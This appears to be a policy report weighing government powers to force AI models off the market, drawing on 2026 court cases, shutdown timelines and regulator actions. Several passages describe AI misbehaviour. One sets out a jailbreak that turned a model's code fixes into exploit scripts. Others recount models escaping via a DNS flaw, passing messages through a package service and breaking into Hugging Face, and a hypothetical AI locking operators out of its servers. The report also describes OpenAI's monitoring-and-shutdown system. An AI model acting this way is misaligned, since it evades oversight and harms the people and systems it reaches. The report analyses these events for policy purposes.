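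On 27 August she made that finding final, ruling that the government had retaliated against Anthropic in violation of the First Amendment. The government's whole rationale was a four-page memo that Michael wrote after Trump and Hegseth made their announcements. The government had also retreated from its claim that Anthropic had a back door into models the military runs. On 4 March, two days after calling the company an unacceptable threat in the memo, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

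The federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit, which heard the challenge under the other statute, disagreed. It refused in April to suspend the label, and on 25 September a panel upheld the label by two votes to one (Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026)). The majority held that judges owe the department more deference on national security, and that the statute applies according to what a supplier does, whatever its motives. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had aimed at hostile actors who use deception. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, warns that ordinary licence terms could now expose a supplier to the label.

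Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The court had not decided by 20 November. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can still exclude Claude under the second statute.

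None of this took a model away from the public, so it is indirect evidence about withdrawal. It is still troubling, because the law in Lin's case already contained safeguards that supporters of a withdrawal power tend to propose. It required an explanation to Congress and a written finding that milder measures would not work. Lin found nothing in the record about which milder measures the department had considered. An official in a hurry can skip such requirements, and the company then has to prove the violation in court.

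A company that appealed an order under the AI Kill Switch Act to the D.C. Circuit could expect the judges to defer to the secretary of homeland security and show little interest in the secretary's motives, unless the full court takes a different approach.

An unwritten power is as open to political misuse as a statute, and its misuse leaves less evidence. Lin could find retaliation because Trump and Hegseth had published their reasons, along with insults. An official who makes the same threat by phone, mentioning a contract or an export licence, may leave no record for a judge to read. Sceptics who oppose a statute for this reason therefore have at least as much reason to fear the calls that developers already receive.

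### What defenders and customers lose

Two days after the June order, security specialists published an open letter to Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, titled "On Transparent AI Cyber Protections" (SC Media's *100 plus cyber leaders experts urge feds not to block Fable access*). Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised it. The signatories, who soon numbered nearly 150 according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), asked the government to lift the controls and to assess AI risks openly and scientifically in future. They argued that defenders had lost their best tools for finding flaws in their own software while foreign adversaries kept improving their own tools.

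The disputed jailbreak shows why it is hard to take a tool away from attackers alone. Katie Moussouris, the outside expert who read Amazon's report, said the researchers gave the models code with known or planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to the everyday request to "fix this code". The researchers then manually turned its repairs into scripts that test the patches. The blogger thezvi, who quotes her in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, notes that an attacker could in theory find the flaw by comparing the repaired code with the original.

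The letter weakened its case by adding that Mythos-class models are "not uniquely good" at this work and that many signatories regularly use other models (Ortutay (2026), in *Cybersecurity executives urge the Trump administration to ease restrictions*). If so, most of them could switch models and lost little. The partners in Project Glasswing, who waited at least two weeks for Mythos 5, probably lost more. Nobody seems to have measured how many flaws went unfixed in that time. The controls also shut out Britain's AI Security Institute, which helps to test Anthropic's models, and Washington refused Keir Starmer's request for a British exemption, according to reports that thezvi collected.

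Ordinary customers lost whatever they had built on Fable 5. *The Off Switch*, advice to businesses from the law firm Chamberlain Hrdlicka, recommends designing systems that can switch to another model, because developers also retire models and raise prices. Developers usually give some warning of those changes, but a withdrawal order may come without any.

So far, withdrawals have mostly interrupted people's work. The damage could be much worse once AI agents help to run banks, power grids and water systems, an objection to the bill that CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes* raises. The more people rely on a model, the more harm officials can do by switching it off, or by leaving it running if it is dangerous.

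### When a withdrawal achieves little

Withdrawing a model reduces the danger only to the extent that attackers could do more with it than with whatever remains available. In June the extra danger may have been close to zero, if Anthropic was right that GPT-5.5 and its own Opus 4.8, which both stayed online, could do the same as the jailbroken Fable 5. According to the open letter, Chinese models were only months behind the best American ones. Open-weight models will be available regardless of what any government orders.

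If the remaining models are nearly as good as the withdrawn one, a withdrawal does little to hinder either attackers or defenders. Sceptics therefore cannot consistently describe the June order as both pointless and crippling for defenders, at least for any one model. Withdrawal causes disruption and a loss of trust whether or not the remaining models are nearly as good.

Customers can also switch to other models. Stamos told The Verge, in remarks quoted by thezvi, that companies were signing backup contracts with non-American suppliers and setting up open-weight models. This was an impression from the first days, without figures. If it is right, each withdrawal reduces the number of customers the next can affect, because later orders will not apply to those who have moved to open-weight models.

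The argument from futility is weaker in two situations. The first is when a model is well ahead of all others, because withdrawing it gives companies months to repair their software. Anthropic made much the same judgment when it kept the first Mythos model from the public. The second is when the model itself is carrying out the attack, as when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July. Cutting off the model then ends that attack, even if rival models stay online.

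### The off switch as a target

CyberScoop's article also compares a compulsory shutdown mechanism to the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the NSA developed in 1993 with built-in access for the government. Researchers found a serious flaw in it a year later. The comparison is loose, as the article partly concedes, because a shutdown mechanism threatens the availability of a service rather than the secrecy of messages. Moreover, the flaw in Clipper let users evade the government's access and did not expose their messages to strangers.

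Even so, a hostile state that gained control of the withdrawal mechanism could, just as it attacked a power grid, turn off the AI tools that defenders use. It might not even need to break in, because if withdrawal orders became routine, it could send a convincing forgery to a developer that had an hour to obey. In June Anthropic had little reason to doubt the letter, because cabinet officials had been calling all day.

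However, companies can already shut down the models they host, as Anthropic's shutdown in June showed. The AI Kill Switch Act would leave the controls with the company, so an attacker would have to break into the same systems as before. The risk grows if a law gives officials a direct technical means of shutting a model down, and orders are easier to forge if companies have no reliable way to check that they are genuine.

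The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) describes a hypothetical rogue AI that has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked out the people trying to stop it. A withdrawal order would be useless by then. This is an argument for requiring developers to keep a means of shutdown that the model cannot reach, and to test it regularly, whether or not officials can order them to use it.

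### What better drafting could fix

Supporters of a statute reply that it can limit the power it creates. The Pentagon litigation shows how much the wording matters. The law before Judge Lin covers the risk that "an adversary" may "subvert" a system, and she held that Anthropic fell outside it. The law before the D.C. Circuit uses the word "manipulate", which the majority read as not requiring bad intent. A withdrawal statute could require evidence of specific harms and rule out action against a company for refusing a contract. In July a defence bill in Congress contained a similar ban on applying the supply-chain label to domestic companies because they decline contract terms (*Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026)). But narrow triggers also exclude some dangers, and the AI Kill Switch Act as drafted would almost certainly not have covered the June jailbreak.

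Graduated measures would address much of the objection that customers depend on these models. If officials had to start with the mildest step that works, a water company might be moved to a weaker assistant instead of losing its assistant overnight. But switching to an older model improves safety only if attackers can't use that model in the same way, so a fallback in June might have spared customers without making anyone safer.

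Review would have to be much faster than ordinary litigation. Lin blocked the Pentagon's measures 17 days after Anthropic sued, which is quick for a court, but the June controls lasted only 18 days. The D.C. Circuit took four weeks just to refuse a suspension. A better rule would make a withdrawal order lapse after a few days unless a judge renewed it. Similarly, in American federal courts, a temporary restraining order that a judge issues without hearing the other side expires after 14 days unless the judge extends it.

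The strongest reply to sceptics is that governments without a written power to withdraw models improvise one. According to the Wall Street Journal, which thezvi quotes, Amodei told Lutnick on 12 June that the letter meant Anthropic could not keep the model available, and Lutnick answered, "That's the point". Chamberlain Hrdlicka's lawyers expect officials to be very tempted to use the tool again because it worked so quickly. Jessica Tillipman, who studies government procurement, argues that unchecked discretion is a form of regulation and tends to provoke heavier rules later. Even thezvi, who dismissed the evidence against Fable 5, thinks the White House needs to be able to demand a withdrawal when it has a good reason.

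Sceptics can answer that officials would still improvise after a statute passed. If a case did not meet the statute's narrow triggers, they could send an export letter or threaten a company's contract. On this argument, a statute would be worth having only if Congress closed the other routes at the same time, making it the federal government's only lawful way to force a model off the American market. That would be much harder to enact than a new power alone, because the agencies that hold the older powers would have to give up some of their authority.

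## Which arrangement acts faster

A legal duty to withdraw an AI model shortens some parts of the time between a danger appearing and the model going out of use, but lengthens others. In the June case, officials spent about a day trying to persuade Anthropic to take its models down, and the models then went offline less than five hours after the letter. Supporters of a withdrawal power tend to assume that an order works faster than a request, and the case seems to support them, but each figure covers only part of the total time.

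A withdrawal has six stages. Somebody detects the danger, the government decides it wants the model withdrawn, and officials notify the developer. The developer then decides what to do, its engineers cut off access, and somebody checks that the model is gone.

| Stage | June 2026 | What a legal duty does to the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detection | Amazon found the flaw and warned officials within about two days of the release | Nothing, unless companies must also report dangers |
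| Government's decision | Less than a day after the warning | Usually lengthens it, because officials need a legal finding |
| Notice | A phone call, then a letter | Shortens it slightly if companies must name a contact |
| Company's decision | Refusal on Friday afternoon, compliance on Friday evening | Shortens it most |
| Technical shutdown | Complete by about 10 pm | Shortens it if companies must prepare in advance |
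| Verification | No published check, though any customer could see that Fable 5 had gone | Adds work, but gives someone the right to look |

The law saves time mainly by shortening the company's decision. A developer that receives a request must be convinced that the danger is real before it gives up revenue. A developer that receives an order backed by criminal penalties only has to confirm that the order is genuine and work out how to obey it, and it can contest the order afterwards.

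Governments tend to decide faster under voluntary arrangements. An official can phone a company on a suspicion, whereas a statute usually requires evidence, a finding and consultation. The AI Kill Switch Act would require the homeland security secretary to consult two other officials first, and the EU's Article 93 normally gives the company ten working days to respond. The June letter went out quickly largely because it needed no sign-off from other departments.

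Even a power with few formalities is only as fast as the official who holds it chooses to be. The export control bureau restricted Anthropic within a day of Amazon's warning, but it was unusually slow with its ordinary work that same year. At a House hearing in July, S&P Global reports, a Republican congressman asked Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, why it had not acted on a letter from four committee chairmen, who had identified high-risk sectors such as chip-making equipment and subsea cables nine months earlier. The bureau had also added nobody to its export blacklist since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008.

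How hard it is to verify a withdrawal depends mostly on what the government wants. Anyone can confirm a complete shutdown by trying to use the model. A block on foreign nationals is much harder to check. So is a repair, because testers have to look for new ways around it. A milder withdrawal may therefore take longer to confirm than a complete shutdown, whether the developer acted on a request or an order.

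### June 2026 in hours

According to Axios, Amazon called officials with its warning on Thursday night, 11 June. Anthropic received the order by letter at 5:21 pm on Friday, about 17 to 24 hours later. NDTV, citing Politico, reports that the effort to persuade Anthropic lasted around 24 hours. That fits only if the count starts with Amazon's call, because Herrera and Nolan date the administration's first contact with Anthropic to Friday. The 24 hours therefore probably include time that officials spent talking to each other.

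By Anthropic's account the government first called at 1 pm on Friday. On that version, the nine hours until users lost access divide as follows:

| Period on 12 June | Length | What was happening |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1:00 to 2:30 pm | 1 hour 30 minutes | The deadline for a voluntary withdrawal runs |
| 2:30 to 5:21 pm | 2 hours 51 minutes | The deadline has passed and the government has not yet issued its order |
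| 5:21 to about 10 pm | About 4 hours 39 minutes | Anthropic has the order and takes the models down |

The request failed after 4 hours 21 minutes, while the order took about 4 hours 39 minutes to work. Anthropic's refusal to meet the officials' deadline does not by itself explain the time between that deadline and the letter, which officials may have spent on further talks or drafting. If officials were talking to Anthropic from early Friday, as the administration maintains, the request took several hours longer to fail.

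Comparing a day of voluntary requests with five hours of compliance makes the order look faster than it was, because much of the preparation happened during the requests. By 5:21 pm Anthropic knew about the flaw, had staff on the phone to the government and had heard that export controls were coming. A company that received the same letter without warning would have had to find out whether it was genuine, what had prompted it and who in the company could decide how to respond. Officials had also learned from the calls that Anthropic would not act voluntarily, which they needed to know before they could describe the controls as a last resort.

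The comparison is also unfair to requests. A failed request has no completion time, so the day of asking is no evidence of how long a successful one takes. Officials also made this request badly. Anthropic wrote that evening that it had received only verbal evidence of the jailbreak, and it was relying on a report that it believed, but wasn't sure, was the basis of the order. A developer deciding whether to withdraw a product from hundreds of millions of people could reasonably want the allegation in writing, and might have answered sooner if it had received one.

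The 4 hours 39 minutes probably overstate how long it takes to comply with an order. Anthropic's leaders were still arguing with officials after learning that the controls were coming, and the company had to work out that it could not exclude foreign nationals without excluding everyone. A letter that simply told Anthropic to switch off two named models would have spared it that step. The time its engineers needed is unknown.

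Anthropic complied quickly with the earlier request about a telecoms customer. Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier*, citing Wired, reports that Anthropic immediately cut off access to Mythos for SK Telecom, South Korea's largest wireless carrier. It adds that the White House had not threatened export controls at that point, which supports the account from Anthropic's side and contradicts the White House's. SK Telecom denies any ties to China. It earned about $1.9 million there in 2024 and employed seven people, but officials were worried about its parent, SK Group, which has much larger Chinese interests.

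An order on that evidence would probably have taken longer, because someone would have had to explain in writing why a customer with such a small Chinese business was dangerous. The request was quick because Anthropic lost only one customer by complying, and perhaps because nobody had to prove anything. The carrier would have been cut off just as quickly if the suspicion had been wrong.

### How quickly a model can stop

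On 18 November 2026 OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes its safeguards from training to public release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document, describes a central system that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. In OpenAI's *Control Room*, which describes the system, the count starts from "a decision to intervene".

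凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese report, explains how Control Room stops a job. Monitoring software tracks what a model is doing and sends Control Room the identifier of any job that should stop. When a job requests more output from the model, the servers check whether it still has permission and refuse if Control Room has marked it as terminated. The servers briefly store recent permissions instead of rechecking them each time, which causes the delay of up to 35 seconds. OpenAI is trying to remove the delay. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the servers refuse every request until it is working again.

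The 35-second figure applies to OpenAI's internal research jobs, such as training runs and tests. Its public services have separate controls for taking a model down, and OpenAI has not said how long they take. Refusing output by default is also much easier in a laboratory, where a false alarm delays some researchers by an afternoon, than in a service that hospitals or banks use. A public model may also run in several companies' data centres, each with its own shutdown control. Still, the figure suggests that the technical stage of withdrawing a hosted model need not take hours if the developer has built the systems to do it quickly.

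On 20 September, according to 日本時事新聞, an OpenAI model in training exploited a flaw in the system that translates internet names into addresses and sent a question to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later. The job stopped two and a half hours after that. Even if the technical halt took the full 35 seconds, it accounted for less than half a percent of that time. The incident took place inside one company, which didn't have to persuade a government or risk losing customers to stop the job.

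Detection can take far longer than that. In July, OpenAI's models used an internal service for software packages to pass messages to each other and reach the internet, before they broke into Hugging Face's systems. The service became unstable on 4 July, and OpenAI began to treat the problem as a security incident the next day. It publicly identified its models as responsible 16 days later, on 21 July. Until then, an official relying on public information would not have known which company to ask or order to stop.

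A law could shorten these stages only indirectly, by requiring companies to monitor their models, report incidents within a day and rehearse a shutdown, as Alex Sobel's proposal for British data centres does. Companies can also adopt such measures voluntarily, and OpenAI built Control Room without a statute requiring it.

### Food recalls in the United States

Recalls of contaminated food in the United States are a useful test of a legal power held in reserve. In January 2011 Congress authorized the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to order food recalls, but the agency must first give the firm a chance to recall the product voluntarily. Defenders of voluntary cooperation recommend a similar arrangement for AI.

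In *The Food and Drug Administration's Food-Recall Process Did Not Always Ensure the Safety of the Nation's Food Supply* (2017), the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services examined 30 voluntary recalls, which auditors picked by judgement from the 1,557 that firms reported to the FDA between October 2012 and early May 2015. On average, firms started their recalls 57 days after the FDA learned of a possible hazard. An earlier alert from the same audit described two especially slow cases, 165 days for nut butter contaminated with salmonella and 81 days for cheese contaminated with listeria.

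The FDA could have threatened an order throughout that period. In 2013 it began the formal procedure against two firms, and both recalled their products before it issued an order. It did not issue a recall order until April 2018, against a company whose capsules of kratom, a plant product, contained salmonella. The formal steps in that case took less than a week.

The 57 days include the time the FDA took to test products, judge how dangerous they were and decide to press for a recall, as well as the time the firms took to act. The auditors found that the agency did not always evaluate hazards promptly or complete its checks on whether recalls had worked. The 2016 alert suggested setting time limits both for the FDA to ask for a recall and for the firm to act. The FDA responded by setting up a team of senior officials to review difficult cases.

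The auditors did not choose the cases at random, so the average does not describe recalls in general, and the FDA replied that most begin within days. Every case was voluntary, so the audit cannot show how fast orders would have been. The comparison with AI is also loose. A food company may need weeks to trace a bad ingredient through its suppliers, and the food is already in people's kitchens, which makes it more like an open-weight model than a hosted one. The lesson that does apply to AI is that officials with the power to compel can still let a request drag on for months when nothing forces them to move from asking to ordering.

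### The one-hour rule for terrorist content

European law on terrorist material online sets one of the shortest deadlines in any field. Since June 2022, a 2021 regulation has allowed an authority in any EU country to order a hosting service, such as a social network or file-sharing site, to remove a piece of terrorist content within one hour of receiving the order. A service that systematically fails to comply can be fined up to 4% of its worldwide turnover.

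Before that, governments mostly relied on voluntary requests. From 2015, a unit at Europol, the EU's police agency, sent companies "referrals" identifying material that appeared to break the companies' own terms. The companies decided what to do and had no legal deadline. In 2018, the European Commission issued a non-binding recommendation that they act on referrals within an hour.

The European Commission counted at least 349 removal orders from authorities in six countries by the end of 2023, according to its first report on the regulation, published in February 2024. Companies missed the one-hour limit for ten of them, meeting it about 97% of the time. The count includes every order the Commission knew of, but it relies on figures from the national authorities.

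These numbers do not show how much time the law saved. Europol reported that companies removed most of what it referred, but its main figures gave the share removed, not the hours taken. Authorities also still choose between sending referrals and orders, which affects the success rate. A rate of 97% is more impressive than it looks if they keep orders for services that ignore referrals, but less so if they send them mainly to large platforms with staff on duty all night.

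The hour also covers only the company's decision and the removal, not the time the police took to find the video, decide that it was illegal and deliver the order. The authority must explain the procedure to a company at least 12 hours before sending its first order, except in an emergency, but companies must name a contact who can receive orders electronically. When a company receives an order from another country, its home authority can review the order within 72 hours, but the company must still meet the one-hour deadline.

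A similar deadline would suit only some withdrawals of AI models. Deleting one video takes a platform almost no effort and affects no other user, so it is most like closing a single account. Shutting down Fable 5 took a product away from hundreds of millions of people. A one-hour limit on that decision would leave a developer little time to notice that the order was based on a mistake, or to warn a customer who had built a critical system on the model.

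### When each arrangement is faster

Whether asking first or ordering at once is faster depends on the time officials need to prepare an order (*a*), the time they wait for an answer to a request (*r*), and the chance that the developer agrees (*p*). If officials ask first and start on the order only after a refusal, the shutdown begins on average after *r* + (1 − *p*)*a*. If they order at once, the shutdown begins after *a*. Asking first is therefore faster on average when *r* is smaller than *p* × *a*.

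| Time to prepare the order | Wait for an answer | Asking first is faster if the chance of agreement is above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 hours | 90 minutes | 38% |
| 24 hours | 90 minutes | 6% |
| 24 hours | 12 hours | 50% |
| 14 days | 24 hours | 7% |

The 14 days in the last row are the ten working days a company normally gets under Article 93. When the law requires that much procedure, a request is worth making even to a developer that will almost certainly refuse. But if officials can send an order within hours, as in June, a request saves time only if the developer is fairly likely to agree. That depends heavily on what they ask for. Anthropic, for example, immediately gave up one telecoms customer but refused to give up two models.

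Officials can draft the order while they wait for the developer's answer, although the formula treats asking and preparing as separate steps. A refusal then adds no delay unless it arrives after the draft is ready. However, a developer that knows about the draft may no longer regard the request as voluntary.

An order is most clearly faster when the developer disputes the danger, when obeying is expensive, and when officials already have their evidence and an uncontested power. A request is faster when the measure is small, when the evidence is too thin or too secret for a formal finding, or when lawyers would need days to decide whether the law covers the case. The food recalls show that a request loses this advantage when *r* has no upper limit. A rule requiring officials to send an order or drop the matter after a fixed time might have shortened the nut butter recall by months. It would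 have made little difference in June, when officials set a 90-minute deadline and acted the same afternoon.

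## Whether companies do what they promise or are asked

Asking a developer to withdraw a model saves time only if the developer is fairly likely to agree. Nobody has measured that likelihood, but two kinds of evidence are relevant. Researchers have checked how well AI companies kept the voluntary commitments they made in 2023 and 2024. Since 2023, regulators in Europe and Asia have asked or ordered AI companies to suspend a service or stop using certain data, and in most cases they published the dates.

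### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the 15 companies that signed the commitments in 2023 and Apple, which joined in July 2024. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. A company earned a point for each question if its own publications up to 31 December 2024 showed that the answer was yes. Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

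The companies' average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple scored lowest at 13%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The first seven companies to sign averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed in September 2023. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments fit the first group's existing practices better. If so, high scores may partly reflect what companies would have done without promising anything.

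Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. The paper gives the average as both 17% and 23%, because it gives Palantir zero in the text and full marks in a table. The next weakest area was rewarding outsiders who report flaws, at 34%. Companies scored best on labelling AI-generated sound and images, at 92%, but this figure is inflated because most companies that produce neither received full marks.

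Sharing information with governments is the promise most similar to withdrawing a model at a government's request, and only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for it. Both had signed agreements giving the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI, access to their models for testing.

A zero in this study means that the researchers found no public proof that a company kept a promise, which doesn't show that the company broke it. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish evidence, and they have good reason to keep quiet about how they guard their weights. The scores can also be too generous. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

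### Safety frameworks after Seoul

The Seoul commitments are easier to check, because each company promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit of February 2025. The number of signatories had grown from 16 to 20 by then. In December 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, listed frameworks from 12 of them (*Frontier AI Safety Policies*). Six had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had written a framework only for AI that runs on devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also counts eight companies that failed to meet the commitment, including all three Chinese signatories.

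Those eight were about ten months late by then. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks before the Seoul summit. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in early February 2025, just before the deadline. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had only a draft by the Paris summit. It set itself a three-month deadline for the final version but took six months.

The published frameworks vary in what they commit a company to. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) rated all 12 of them on 65 criteria, taken largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores were low, which the researchers think may be natural in such a young field. More seriously, they found many commitments too vague for an outsider to predict what a company would do, or to tell afterwards whether it kept its word. An official trying to hold a developer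 to its framework in an emergency would face the same difficulty.

A company may also publish a framework without following it. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) notes that outsiders often cannot tell whether a company is complying, and proposes that independent reviewers check. Anthropic and G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, had already promised to commission such reviews.

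Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large frontier developers to publish their frameworks, so publication no longer shows whether the leading American companies keep a voluntary promise. It still does for signatories the law does not cover, which probably include the Chinese ones.

It is too early to judge whether companies are complying with the September 2026 accord, because signatories have until 31 December to hire auditors. The companies apparently do not have to publish the auditors' findings, so in January the public may learn only that each company has hired an auditor.

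### Good scores and hard requests

Companies can earn most of the credit in these assessments with documents and programmes prepared in their own time, whereas a withdrawal costs revenue and may have to happen within hours. Anthropic had the second-highest score on the White House commitments and was one of two companies credited with sharing information with the government. Yet in June 2026 it declined to take its models down, which did not break any commitment. Its high score was accurate, but officials could not have used it to predict how the company would respond.

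By contrast, DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, signed neither set of commitments but suspended downloads of its app in South Korea when the regulator asked. Companies' responses to regulators are therefore better evidence of whether they would withdraw a model than their record of keeping general promises.

### What companies did when regulators acted

Most of the cases below concern privacy law. In two of them, a regulator wanted a company to stop training a model on people's posts, and no model left the market.

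| Case | Request or order | What happened | Days to action | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Italy, ChatGPT | Order, 30 March 2023 | OpenAI blocked users in Italy | 1 | Obeyed |
| Ireland, Meta's AI training | Request, by June 2024 | Meta paused its plans by 14 June | Unknown, as the request is undated | Obeyed under protest |
| Ireland, X's training of Grok | Court application, 8 August 2024 | X agreed to suspend its use of the data | Same day | Settled before a ruling |
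| Italy, DeepSeek | Order, 30 January 2025 | DeepSeek had already removed its app but denied that EU law applied | Website still open on the day of the order | Contested |
| South Korea, DeepSeek | Request, between 31 January and 15 February 2025 | DeepSeek stopped new downloads on 15 February | At most 15 | Obeyed |
| Berlin, DeepSeek | Request, 6 May 2025 | The apps stayed in German stores | No action after 52 | Not obeyed |
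| Berlin, Apple and Google | Request, 27 June 2025 | Both kept the DeepSeek app | No action after seven months | Not obeyed |
| Indonesia, Grok | Block, 10 January 2026 | The government cut off access for 22 days | Immediate | Needed no consent |
| Malaysia, Grok | Block, 11 January 2026 | The government cut off access for 12 days | Immediate | Needed no consent |

### Italy's orders to OpenAI and DeepSeek

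Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered both OpenAI and DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, with very different results. The order against OpenAI took effect on receipt and gave the company 20 days to explain what it had done to comply. According to IRIS Merlin, a European database of media law, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT for users in Italy and told the regulator it was willing to cooperate.

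OpenAI and the Garante met on 5 April 2023. Within two days OpenAI had offered to work with the regulator and asked it to lift the order, according to the Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). The regulator then gave the company until 30 April to meet conditions on transparency, users' rights and the legal basis for training on their data (Garante's *ChatGPT* (2023)). ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April. The Garante still fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024 for its early practices, and OpenAI appealed.

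The Garante, Italy's data protection regulator, asked DeepSeek for information on 28 January 2025. The company replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market and had no plans to, had removed its app from Italian stores, and was not subject to the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) confirms that the app had been removed but found that existing users could still use the service through its website. The regulator therefore ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data immediately or face fines and criminal penalties.

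DeepSeek had thus withdrawn its app before anyone ordered it to. The removal looks less like cooperation than support for its argument that it was outside Italian jurisdiction. *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026) found the ban still in force a year later, whereas OpenAI had negotiated its return in four weeks.

### DeepSeek in Seoul and Berlin

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission wrote to DeepSeek on 31 January 2025, soon after the chatbot became popular there. DeepSeek appointed a local agent on 10 February. The company admitted that it had paid too little attention to local privacy law, and the commission recommended that it suspend the service while it fixed the problems. New downloads stopped at 6 pm on 15 February, according to Asia Business Daily's *Temporarily Suspended from 6 p.m. on the 15th* (2025).

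The commission thought this was the first time DeepSeek had voluntarily suspended its service (The Korea Times (2025)), but the company said it had removed its app in Italy more than two weeks earlier. The Korean measure was narrow. People who already had the app could keep using it, the website was still available, and the commission could only advise users not to enter personal information (Fortune's *China's DeepSeek is no longer on South Korea's app stores* (2025)).

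In April the commission reported that DeepSeek had sent users' prompts without their consent to a subsidiary of ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. It recommended that DeepSeek delete those prompts. Lee (2025) writes in *DeepSeek's data practices trigger regulatory action in South Korea* that a refusal might have led to a formal investigation. Christakis and Raj add that the recommendations became as binding as orders once DeepSeek accepted them.

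The app was available again on 28 April. Christakis and Raj write that DeepSeek accepted the recommendations, but Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* describes the acceptance as partial and quotes an official who could not yet confirm that the company had deleted the prompts. The public could see that DeepSeek had stopped the downloads, but only the company's records could show whether it had deleted the data.

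On 6 May 2025, Berlin's privacy regulator asked DeepSeek to remove its apps from German stores, stop sending users' data to China, or meet the legal conditions for those transfers. DeepSeek had done none of these by 27 June, and the regulator then reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the Digital Services Act (Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection, 2025). The companies had to review the report but did not have to act on it, and both kept the app in their stores.

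Berlin's legal argument may have been part of the problem. It relied on the GDPR's rules for transferring data out of the EU, but Christakis argues that those rules do not cover a foreign company that collects data directly from its users. On that view, DeepSeek still had other duties under the GDPR, but Apple and Google had a reason to hesitate before removing a popular app.

DeepSeek obeyed another European regulator that same month. On 21 May the Greek data protection authority ordered it to appoint a representative in the EU, and by 28 May it had hired a firm in Vienna. The two demands differed both in legal force and in their effect on DeepSeek's business, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of legal force. Hiring a representative costs little, while leaving the German app stores would have lost DeepSeek new users in Europe's largest economy.

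### Ireland's request and its court case

Ireland's Data Protection Commission supervises Meta for the whole EU because Meta runs its European business from Dublin. In March 2024 Meta told the commission that it planned to train its language model on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts. The plan was due to take effect on 26 June (Silicon Republic). The commission raised concerns, and on 14 June it welcomed Meta's decision to pause the plan (Data Protection Commission's *The DPC's Engagement with Meta on AI* (2024)).

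Meta agreed to delay AI training in Europe after the Irish regulator intervened, but said it was "disappointed by the request" and still confident that its approach was lawful, according to Irish Legal News' *Meta delays AI training roll-out in Europe following Irish regulator intervention*. The pause lasted about 11 months. Meta then planned to begin training on 27 May 2025, after giving users more notice and an easier way to object, according to the Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025).

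X began using Europeans' public posts to train Grok, xAI's chatbot, on 7 May 2024. After talks with X failed to settle the matter, Ireland's Data Protection Commission asked the High Court for an urgent order on 8 August, the first time it had used that power. X agreed the same day to suspend its use of posts collected up to 1 August (Data Protection Commission's *The DPC welcomes X's agreement to suspend its processing of personal data* (2024)).

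The judge accepted that the case was urgent, partly because X had put protective measures in place only months after it began using the data. X had used the data for three months, but it gave way within a day of the commission going to court. The commission dropped the case on 4 September, when X made its undertaking permanent (Data Protection Commission (2024)). The commission therefore got what it wanted without a ruling, by showing that it was ready to seek an order.

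### Blocking Grok in Indonesia and Malaysia

In January 2026 people were using Grok to turn photographs of women and children into sexualised images. Indonesia blocked the chatbot on 10 January and Malaysia did so the next day. Malaysia's communications regulator had already sent notices to X and xAI that month, and judged their answers inadequate because the companies relied mainly on users to report the images. Both governments blocked access within their own countries without needing the company's agreement.

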